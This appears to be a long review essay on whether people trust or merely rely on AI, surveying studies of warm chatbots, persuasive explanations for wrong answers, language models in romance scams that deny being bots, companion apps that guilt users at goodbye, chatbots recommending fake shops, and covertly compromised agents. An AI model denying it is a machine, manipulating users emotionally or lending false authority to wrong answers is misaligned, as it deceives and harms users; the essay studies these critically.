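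The trust game has its own weakness, which older studies illustrate. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people showed less trust when an AI made the other player's decision than when a human did (0.62 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1). But in an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, which *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes, players risked more coins with an opponent they believed to be an AI than with one they believed to be human. Both opponents were in fact AI, but the "human" one had human-like quirks, such as irregular pauses. Wu and colleagues suggested that players preferred the AI because it seemed to have no feelings and to behave consistently.

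If so, those players risked their coins because they took the AI for a predictable machine, which is a clear example of reliance in Baier's sense. The amount someone stakes shows how much she is prepared to risk, but not whether she expects goodwill or just regular behaviour.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

People may need more than a few minutes to form any view of a chatbot's motives. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly altered the model's internal activity to control how relationship-seeking it was, and randomly assigned each participant to one of five levels. These ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to a warm one that expressed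 emotions and talked about experiences it claimed to have had.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All of the measures ran from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| Seeing the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
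| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) |

People relied more on the relationship-seeking versions, although they did not find them more helpful. This fits Masotti's argument, which implies that a caring manner raises reliance without a matching gain in usefulness. The effect was small, though, and Kirk and colleagues had no scale for trust itself. On average, participants in every group still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

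Warmth affected how conscious AI *seemed* more than twice as much as it affected whether people thought AI really *was* conscious, and most participants still thought it was not. This looks like the politeness that Nass and colleagues studied, where people responded socially in a way they didn't fully endorse. A month later, daily conversations had changed beliefs about what AI really is, but a single conversation had produced no detectable change, so the social response may gradually turn into belief.

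Asking people about machine minds can also give them ideas they did not already have. In a separate survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 75% rated the chatbot they had just used as conscious and 78% as empathetic. But when an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one person in two hundred mentioned consciousness. Participants talked about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it answered. People who rate a chatbot as empathetic may mean only that its replies were considerate, just as someone might call a novel compassionate without thinking that the book feels anything.

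More warmth from a chatbot doesn't always increase attachment or trust. In the four-week trial, attachment was highest with moderately relationship-seeking versions and lower with the most extreme one. *CompanionSim* (2026) measured affective trust (feelings about the other party) and cognitive trust (judgements of competence) separately, and reports that both fell when a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with the user. People also rated the chatbot as less likeable and less human. They seem to take some displays of closeness as a reason for suspicion.

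### Betrayal and blame

None of these experiments measured what people feel when a machine lets them down. Kirk and colleagues came closest, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the trial. The 44% who did were on average much sadder about the conversations ending than those who didn't. But sadness at a parting isn't a feeling of betrayal, and people can feel it about objects too, such as a house they have moved out of.

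In a case from outside the laboratory, users of the companion app Replika reported great distress when its owner removed certain features. Masotti cites this as an example of the harm that misplaced trust can do, but the distress doesn't show whom these users had trusted. Some may have felt that their companion had turned cold on them. Others may have thought that the company had damaged a blameless companion, and their complaint would support Schneier's view.

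Direct evidence about blame suggests that people don't fully trust machines. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a cooperation game in groups, and researchers told some of them that one teammate was an AI. These participants described the AI as trustworthy and fair, and those who trusted it more contributed more to the group. Yet they saw it more as a tool than as a teammate, and most said they wouldn't blame it for failures.

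"Fair" is a moral word, so these people were willing to describe a machine in moral terms. But most of them weren't ready to hold it responsible, as Holton and Walker think trust requires. The question was also hypothetical for most of them, because they thought the AI had helped the group succeed. Someone who has just lost money because of an AI teammate might answer differently.

The evidence so far suggests that people commonly believe machines, act on their output and respond to them socially. There is much less evidence that many people expect goodwill from machines or hold them responsible. At least some of this behaviour counts as trust on Nguyen's and Ferrario's accounts. On Ryan's definition, most of it is reliance accompanied by feelings that people don't fully believe in, and fewer people may be making the mistake he describes than he supposes. Masotti's invented characters Alan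 and Jason do make that mistake, but it is still unclear how common such people are.

An experiment could distinguish trust from reliance more directly by keeping the risk the same. Researchers might offer people an 80% chance of a good result that depended on a stranger's choice, an assistant's choice or a ball drawn from an urn. People who merely rely on the assistant should treat it like the urn. Those who trust it fear betrayal as well as loss, so they might demand better odds from it than from the urn, as they might from the stranger.

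The researchers could then have the assistant give everyone the same bad advice about a painkiller. They would tell some participants that its database was out of date, and others that the pharmacy had instructed it to recommend the pharmacy's own brand. If participants in the second group resented the pharmacy and not the assistant, Schneier would be right about whom they had trusted. If they still resented the assistant, they would be treating it as something that could have refused the instruction.

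## Can presentation raise trust when the system is wrong?

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant wrongly tells two customers that ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets. It gives the first customer a simple yes, and the second a yes with a reference to a pharmacology textbook and a reassuring percentage. If the second customer trusts the answer more, presentation has raised her trust without making the assistant more trustworthy. Presentation can also keep trust steady while the assistant becomes less trustworthy, as might happen after its faulty update.

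### How people judge what they cannot check

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) presents MATCH, a model of how people come to trust an AI system. The name stands for the AI model's attributes, the system's affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics.

Liao and Sundar list three attributes that make a system deserve trust: its ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it, and the integrity of the process by which it reaches its answers. A customer can't observe these directly. She sees only cues, which reach her through affordances, a psychology term for features that suggest what someone can do with a thing. An AI system's affordances are the content it generates, the displays that explain it or report its performance, and the ways of interacting with it, including its visual design.

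Even an accuracy figure is only a cue to the assistant's real ability, which is how often it is right about the interactions customers ask about. The pharmacy might have measured its accuracy on easier questions.

MATCH takes its account of what people do with cues from older research on persuasion. In systematic (or analytic) processing, people examine the information itself. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb to a cue. A pharmacist can ask whether an answer about ibuprofen makes pharmacological sense. A customer who can't do this may use rules such as these:

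- An authority on the subject is probably right.
- Machines are more reliable than people.
- A system that can explain itself must be capable.
- An explanation with numbers in it comes from a more intelligent system.

People fall back on such rules when they lack the ability or the motivation to examine the content. The customer may not know any pharmacology, or she may know some but be too unwell or rushed to use it. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people about websites, in which participants mentioned a site's appearance more often than any other cue.

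Everyone needs rules of thumb, and they are sometimes reasonable. For instance, some people judge an AI system to be good when it agrees with them. This rule is poor for beginners but acceptable for experts, whose own opinions are usually right.

Liao and Sundar call a trustworthiness cue *warranted* if it meets three conditions. The system's builders must use the cue truthfully, the cue must reflect something that makes the system trustworthy, and it must lead users to trust the system about as much as they should. They test the last condition as Jacovi and colleagues test for warranted trust, by changing the system's quality and checking whether trust changes too. A reference to a textbook would fail this test if customers trusted an answer equally whether or not the book supported it.

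To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar also want the industry to prefer *expensive* cues. They borrow the idea from evolutionary theories of signalling, which hold that a signal stays reliable if it is too hard to fake for those who lack the quality it signals. A certificate from an established review board is expensive in this sense, though they admit that small companies may be unable to pay for it. A textbook reference used to take some effort too, because the writer had to find the book and preferably read it, but a language model can now add one to any claim with almost no effort.

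### An experiment with explanations for wrong answers

A 2026 experiment measured how much people still trusted a language model's wrong answer when the model explained it well. The researchers had in mind what they call an adversarial explanation attack, in which an attacker manipulates a system's explanations to steer people towards its wrong answers.

The 205 participants came from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. An AI answered 10 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly, and explained each answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

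Llama 3.3, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed, wrote the explanations under instructions to assume the given answer was correct and persuade the reader of it. The explanations varied in four ways.

| What varied | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | What would have changed the answer; the decisive features; an analogy; step by step; a statement of uncertainty; a different way of framing the matter; plain |
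| Evidence | Citations and statistics; equations or proofs; only the model's general patterns |
| Style | Flattering; empathetic; neutral |
| Format | Visual emphasis, such as bullet points and emojis; plain prose |

One sample question was what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI answered that the epiglottis moves upwards, when in fact it folds down. In its explanation, the AI sympathised with how overwhelming biology can feel, compared the epiglottis to a smart lid, and cited a well-known physiology textbook with its ISBN. The textbook is real, so a participant who recognised it would have had one more reason to believe the wrong answer.

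### Measuring how much trust survives an error

The experiment's main measure is the *trust miscalibration gap*. For a question *q* and a style of explanation *s*, it is

Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = mean trust in the wrong answer to *q*, explained in style *s* − mean trust in the right answer to *q*

The *trust-retention ratio* expresses the same comparison as a share:

retention = mean trust in wrong answers / mean trust in right answers

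Suppose four customers rate their trust in a correct answer about ibuprofen as 6, 6, 5 and 3, a mean of 5. Four others rate their trust in a wrong answer with a textbook reference as 6, 5, 4 and 3, a mean of 4.5. The gap is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and the retention ratio is 4.5 / 5 = 0.9, so the wrong answer received 90% as much trust as the correct one.

A gap of zero means that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Perfect judges would rate every right answer 7 and every wrong one 1, for a gap of −6 and a retention ratio of 0.14. The ratio can't reach zero because the scale starts at 1, so it makes trust look a little more durable than it is.

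In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases they rated wrong answers 4.53 and right answers 4.59 (a retention ratio of 0.99), a difference that was not statistically significant.

This result exaggerates the power of explanations, because participants gave their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who knew that the epiglottis folds down would probably have said that she relied on her own knowledge, so the comparison would have excluded her. People who relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers 4.47 and right answers 5.76. Averaged over everyone, trust in wrong answers was still high, at about 4.43 compared with 4.81 for right ones, a gap of −0.38 and a ratio of 0.92.

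### Which wrong answers people believed

The subject made a large difference.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 | 1.11 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 | 1.07 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 | 0.79 |
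| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 | 0.78 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 | 0.74 |

In medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Perhaps the wrong answers in these subjects happened to sound right to laypeople, as the one about the epiglottis moving upward does. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to resist an explanation in subjects where it can sound factual and authoritative. Either way, a customer asking about drug interactions is poorly placed to notice an error.

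Question difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 and right ones 4.98, so people often noticed that something was wrong. On hard questions, wrong answers scored 4.73, about 0.2 higher than right ones. MATCH predicts this, since people who can't assess an answer have to judge it by its cues.

These comparisons show how much trust remains when an answer is wrong. The researchers also compared ways of presenting wrong answers to see whether presentation can raise trust. Citations and statistics raised it most consistently, earning more trust than an explanation without outside evidence in nearly every subject. In mathematics, equations did about as well. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or empathy. The researchers conclude that explanations persuade best when they resemble expert communication.

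The preference for a neutral tone doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment in which a conversational style made a false health claim more credible. Someone worried about cancer may need sympathy, unlike someone answering an exam question about swallowing. A conversational style also needn't be emotional, since a pharmacist can talk informally to a customer without expressing sympathy.

The experiment's ranking of whole combinations deserves much less confidence than its averages for each kind of evidence and tone, which rest on many more ratings. The best two combinations, with gaps of +0.91 and +0.86, both had citations and a neutral tone. But there were 126 possible combinations, so participants rated each one's wrong answers only about 45 times on average. Equations appeared in half of the top ten combinations and in all of the bottom ten. The researchers used equations only for mathematical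 and logical questions, which would have left each of these combinations with even fewer ratings, and small samples tend to produce extreme results in both directions. A neutral tone appeared in six of the top ten combinations and six of the bottom ten.

### The people most affected

The researchers conclude that younger people, people with less education and people who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable. Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 below right ones, while the gap in the older groups was 0.48 to 1.07. The gap was nearly 0.6 among people with a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with about 0.2 among those with some college education or a two-year degree. The younger and less educated groups may partly overlap, because many participants were of student age, and students have some college education but no degree yet.

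Whether people who already trusted AI were more vulnerable depends on the measure. Those who trusted it strongly rated their trust in right answers at 5.78 and in wrong answers at 4.61. This gap of 1.17 was the largest of any group, so they were the best at telling the two apart. The researchers count them as vulnerable because they still trusted wrong answers more than sceptics did. That level of trust matters more than the gap to an attacker who only wants people to accept a false answer, but the gap is at least as important to a pharmacy deciding whether its customers can use the assistant safely.

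Some of these groups were also tiny. Only five participants were 65 or older, and people who strongly trusted AI gave about as many ratings as five participants would.

### Trust over forty questions

Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. Yet average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 towards the end, and participants' trust in an answer did not measurably depend on whether the previous one was right. Their general trust in AI also hardly changed. About 10% went from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, but about 11% moved in the opposite direction.

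The researchers also report that trust fell to nearly 2 after a participant had "detected" ten attacks in a row, and rose above 5.8 after ten answers without a detection. But they counted any rating of 1 to 3 as a detection, whether or not the participant had spotted an error. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row probably tends to give low ratings, so the eleventh would be low even if they had learned nothing from the first ten answers. The small overall decline is better evidence that experience made people more cautious.

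The estimates are doubtful as a lower bound. The researchers regard them as one because real systems add other cues, such as a history of past conversations, but the survey also discouraged participants from looking anything up. It warned those who left the page, and the researchers excluded nine who did so more than five times, which was a sensible way to keep people's attention. Many people searched the web in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, which allowed it, and a customer in a pharmacy can also ask the person behind the counter.

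Participants also had nothing to lose by rating their trust in a wrong answer 6 out of 7. The rating measures how much trust they said they had, and someone who gives a claim about the epiglottis a 6 might still want a second opinion before throat surgery.

### Following advice without trusting it

Measuring whether people act on an AI's advice avoids the problem of self-reported trust. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Psychologists use such questions to separate quick intuition from deliberate reasoning, often called System 1 and System 2.

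Shaw and Nave regard AI as a third system that influences the other two, intuition and deliberation, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), which belongs to the business school where they work. Their main prediction is *cognitive surrender*, in which a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, which *PAUSE* (2026) describes as delegating a particular task while one's own reasoning stays engaged. An accountant who uses a calculator is offloading if she would notice an absurd total, but has surrendered if she would copy down any total it displayed.

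In an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted a chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was faulty. A drop of only 13 percentage points suggests that most of them would have followed the chatbot whether its advice was right or wrong.

But following advice isn't the same as trusting it. A participant may have reached the same answer herself, which is especially likely on questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Or she may have had no idea and thought the chatbot's suggestion was better than a guess. The programmer who pasted in code she suspected was faulty followed the machine while distrusting it. People also don't always follow advice they trust. A patient can trust her doctor's advice to give up smoking and still smoke.

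Cognitive surrender is closer to trust, at least as Nguyen and Ferrario understand it, because it involves accepting an answer without scrutiny. Researchers can't tell from the percentages alone how often this happened. They would also have to record whether participants worked through the problem and how sure they were of the final answer. Someone who followed faulty advice without working anything out, and would have bet heavily on the answer, trusted that advice on most of the less demanding accounts of trust.

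Letting people decline to answer would also help, because a doubtful participant wouldn't have to choose between the chatbot's answer and her own guess. But AI advice seems to make people less willing to decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. That makes it harder to dismiss such results by saying that participants had no reason to care, although a small payment for accuracy is a much weaker incentive than the risk of taking the wrong tablet.

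### Reading confidence into speed

People also judge how sure an adviser is, and an AI can seem certain without saying so. In 2026, Colombatto and Fleming published a study of how people infer an AI's confidence from cues such as how quickly it responds.

How quickly a person answers is a reasonable clue to how sure they are. A pharmacist who answers at once has probably met the question before, while one who pauses may be unsure. But a chat assistant's speed depends on things like how busy the provider's computers are and how long the answer is. Some systems also work through more steps on a difficult question, which takes longer but can improve the answer. A customer who takes that delay as a sign of doubt would then trust the assistant less on the questions it had worked through most thoroughly.

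In MATCH, speed would be a cue that comes from interaction with the system and is weak evidence of its ability. Liao and Sundar accept that such cues are often unavoidable because they serve some other purpose. A pharmacy might provide quick answers because customers want them, without trying to seem confident. The speed can still lead to misplaced trust, and an attacker could deliberately create the same impression by making a poor assistant respond instantly.

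### When people trust AI too little

People can also distrust a system when it is right, as some of the studies of algorithmic advice reviewed in *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggest. In the experiment on explanations, participants who strongly distrusted AI rated right answers 3.60 and wrong answers 3.65. They avoided being fooled by the wrong answers only by distrusting the right ones too. This group was only four or five people, though, so the result is more an illustration than a finding.

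Participants on average rated their trust in the AI's correct answers at only 4.81 out of 7. Whether that is too little depends on whether we judge it against each answer or against the system's overall record. Judged against each answer, it seems too low, because the answers were correct. But the AI was wrong on three questions out of four, and anyone who had worked this out would have been right to doubt all its answers.

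Shaw and Nave's percentages can illustrate how too little trust might lead to more wrong answers. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is right on 95 of 100 questions, and its customers follow right and wrong advice at the rates Shaw and Nave found. They would reject about seven right answers and one wrong one. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, customers would end up with about 89 correct answers, compared with 95 if they had followed the assistant every time.

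On the same assumptions, rejecting advice at these rates leaves customers better off only when the assistant is wrong more than about 27% of the time. The rates would probably change with the assistant's accuracy, so the exact threshold means little. But customers of a good assistant would benefit from being more suspicious only if they mainly doubted its wrong answers, and a textbook reference doesn't help them do that, because the assistant can attach one to any answer.

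## How people use artificial agents to win trust

An assistant can cite a textbook for a wrong answer without anyone having planned it. But sometimes a person or company behind the agent wants people's trust and intends to use it, as when a scammer has a language model write his love letters. The fault may then lie with the operator, the company that made the model, an outsider who interfered with it, or perhaps the machine.

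### Romance-baiting scams

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run these scams from compounds in South-East Asia. Many of the people who write the messages have been trafficked and face violence if they miss their quotas.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims to find out how far AI could take over this work. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

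Workers first message many strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They talk to the rest every day, following a playbook and usually posing as someone rich and attractive. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask about the details of her job. Once a victim trusts the worker, a senior colleague takes over and extracts the money.

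In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the conversations that come before any talk of large investments. Gressel and colleagues think language models could do most of this work because the conversations are scripted and take place in text. The interviews suggest that low-level workers handle these early conversations in other compounds too.

All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. But none reported that a model handled the whole trust-building stage alone. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

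Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI plays some part in this harm, though it is unclear how large a part. A worker who uses AI to write fluent Portuguese can deceive people he couldn't have reached before, but the syndicates were already making large profits without AI.

### A week of messages from a machine

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could win trust by itself. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would exchange WhatsApp messages with two people for seven days. One of the two was actually an agent built on language models. It made small typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night, and the researchers had instructed it to deny being an AI. The human partner was a member of university staff with six hours' training. Both followed agendas based on scammers' playbooks,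 but kept the conversation platonic.

On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fraudulent investment. Participants also filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Overall trust | Higher for the language model (p = 0.007) |
| Emotional trust | Higher for the language model (p = 0.004) |
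| Feeling of connection | Higher for the language model (p = 0.020) |
| Reliability | No significant difference (p = 0.076) |
| Installed the app | 46% for the language model, 18% for the human |

The model's advantage was mostly emotional. One participant called it "a very good listener", and people sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

Only 22 people completed the study, most of them from one university's community and its contacts, and another ten withdrew. The difference in compliance is therefore between about ten people and four. The model also recommended a productivity tool while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some participants may just have had more use for the tool.

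The human partners were probably easier to beat than real scammers, who have months of practice and suffer if they fail. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that university people are harder to fool than the syndicates' usual targets. That may be true, but these participants had agreed in advance to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas someone who gets a wrong-number message can delete it. The experiment, in which nobody was harmed, is good evidence that a language model can win a stranger's trust within a week, but weak evidence that models are better at this than professional criminals.

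### A friend who did not exist

Participants' trust was misplaced whichever side is right in the philosophical dispute over trust in machines. Depending on their sex, they thought they were getting to know a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. They made no category mistake, because they thought they were trusting a person. Ryan would say that their trust was misplaced because that person did not exist. Nguyen and Ferrario, who accept that people can trust machines, would have to agree that it was misplaced, because the agent was lying about what it was and working towards a request that participants knew nothing about.

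One participant had asked their partner about using AI to write the replies, and believed the denial. The participant later said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants had explained away the earlier signs. For example, when the agent forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted the excuse.

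Participants' trust in the human partners was also misplaced, because these partners had an invented persona, a playbook and a hidden request too. So in this experiment it made no moral difference whether a machine or a person wrote the messages. In a real scam, the syndicate chooses to deceive, and using a machine would only make the deception cheaper and perhaps more effective.

That doesn't clear the companies that make the models. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then gave each model five blunt requests, such as asking whether it was a bot, and repeated each request 20 times. None ever admitted being a bot. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently. But if a company's model will deny being a machine whenever a customer tells it to, the company has made the scammer's work easier and could have foreseen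 this.

A company is harder to blame for failing to notice the scam. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none detected the scam. The few conversations the filters flagged contained harmless remarks, such as a joke about someone's awkwardness. The filters check one message at a time, and a message asking how someone's day went is manipulative only because of the plan behind it.

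### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Their makers aren't committing fraud, but many earn more when customers stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how such apps respond when a user says goodbye.

The researchers tested six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o, a language model playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, implied that they would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never replied in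 this way. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although the farewells were scripted and only the apps' replies were real.

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye to it. The chatbot's reply varied by group, and participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

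| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

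The paper's headline result is that these replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, but even the most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than an ordinary goodbye did. People who talk to a companion every day could lose much more time, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

It also doesn't show that the replies win trust. Participants stayed to find out what the chatbot was going to say, or because it had annoyed them and they wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot wrote that it was grabbing their arm. In a later experiment, such replies made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. A chatbot that replies this way seems to lose whatever trust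 the earlier conversation had built.

The companies may not have planned these replies. Flourish produced none of them, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign that a company's aims shape what its app does, and they may be right. But several of the other apps let people talk to a range of characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters themselves. A clingy character may plead with the user because that is its role, whatever the company wants. The company is still responsible if it knows about such replies and keeps them because they hold people's attention.

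### What users notice and whom they blame

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that misleads or pressures people into something they would not otherwise do, such as one that makes a subscription hard to cancel. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend the term to manipulative or deceptive conversation by language models, whether or not anyone designed it. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked them what they noticed and who was responsible.

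Participants readily objected when a chatbot claimed false authority, pried into private matters or seemed to have something to sell. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal for a chatbot, especially when concentrating on a task. Some recognised a manipulative reply and still preferred it because they found it comforting or entertaining. Outside the study, people would probably notice even less, since nobody shows them a neutral reply for comparison.

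Participants blamed the companies and developers, the model itself or the people who use it, and often said that responsibility was shared or unclear. Holton and Walker think that trusting someone includes holding them responsible, so the participants who blamed the model may have been treating it as something that can be trusted. But some of them may have meant only that the model had caused the problem, as when people blame the weather for a late train.

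### Borrowed trust in online shops

Suppose the pharmacy has run out of the woman's tablets, and she asks its assistant where else she can buy them. The assistant names a website she has never heard of, and she orders from the site because the assistant suggested it. This is borrowed trust, which someone places in one thing because of the standing of another.

People often trust someone on the recommendation of a person they already trust, as when a doctor recommends a surgeon. This is often sensible, but the recommendation is only as good as the recommender's judgement in that particular matter. A hospital pharmacist who has checked an AI assistant's answers on drug interactions for months still has no evidence that it can tell an honest shop from a dishonest one. And if Schneier is right that people mistake AI services for friends, they may take a search result for a friend's recommendation.

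Assistants influence what people buy. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* cites a survey in which half of Americans who shop with AI said they had at least sometimes left their usual brand on its recommendation. The survey relies on people's own accounts of why they switched.

Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, tested where such recommendations lead by asking ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands. It collected 6,795 answers, and news outlets reported the results in November 2026. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment,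 and 9% warned against it. In one case, Perplexity gave the wrong page as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and called it the best place to start for authentic goods (*Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas*, Infobae, 2026).

Podqi has a commercial interest in alarming results, and Infobae points out that one of the 151 brands is a Podqi client. Podqi also defines "risky" broadly. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that Podqi classed 718 web domains as risky, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. A dead domain is a risk because someone else could register it and open a fake shop there, but shoppers cannot lose money on it until that happens.

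Podqi's count included answers in which the chatbot warned about the site. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of all answers, but only about 5% of answers recommended one. The share in everyday shopping may well be lower, because Podqi wrote the questions and, as Clubic's *Chatbots IA* notes, chose brands that included streetwear labels counterfeiters often copy. The security company Netcraft asked four chatbots about the login pages of large banks and retailers and found malicious links in 1.7% of the answers, according to its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*.

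Neither test shows that a shopper lost money. A case involving the British shoe and handbag brand Russell & Bromley comes closer to showing harm. The company went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website. When the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for the brand's popular bags, ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the old site. Futurism suggests that a customer who asks such a specific question may be less wary because she expects the answer to come from the brand itself. TechSpot reports that the copies take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details. OpenAI said it had removed them from its search index, and it is unclear how many customers had reached them through ChatGPT.

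Whoever built the fake shop is the main wrongdoer. But an assistant that calls a shop a good place to buy gives it credibility that a web address alone wouldn't. If the company behind the assistant can't reliably tell real shops from fake ones, it shouldn't let the assistant vouch for shops.

### Agents that an outsider has compromised

An attacker can exploit people's trust in an assistant from outside, as a fake shop does, or interfere with the assistant itself so that it works against its user while appearing normal. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares this second kind of attack with a fraudulent email. People may wonder whether an unexpected email is safe, but when they have given an agent a job, they mostly want to know whether it has finished.

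Li and colleagues built a simulated workplace and recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI frequently. With an agent's help, each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or planning a trip. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. For example, the hiring assistant gave a manipulated ranking of candidates, and the travel assistant inflated a price to favour one seller. Afterwards, participants answered open-ended questions about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

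Among people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd and 2.7% could say what was wrong. Across all groups, including those with stronger warnings, 14.1% noticed something odd.

Most people noticed no attack, but the exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes. It describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the groups were equal, about 18% of people overall would have noticed an attack. Elsewhere the paper counts 85 people, or 28%, as having noticed one, perhaps because each person had three chances to do so.

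Every participant worked with compromised agents, so some of the 8.6% who reported something odd might have said the same of a normal agent. The 2.7% who identified the problem are therefore a better measure of detection.

Li and colleagues also conclude that technical experts were often more easily deceived than other people. In the group with the disclaimer, 6.8% of experts (about five of 69) noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the rest (about eleven of 114). This difference is too small to show that expertise made people easier to deceive, but the results do suggest that it gave little protection.

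The study shows how an attack could succeed, but no real attack took place. Participants chose between invented candidates and had no money at stake, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work. Still, people who missed an attack often said they trusted such agents more afterwards, even though the agent had worked against them. This is close to the opposite of what Jacovi and colleagues require for warranted trust.

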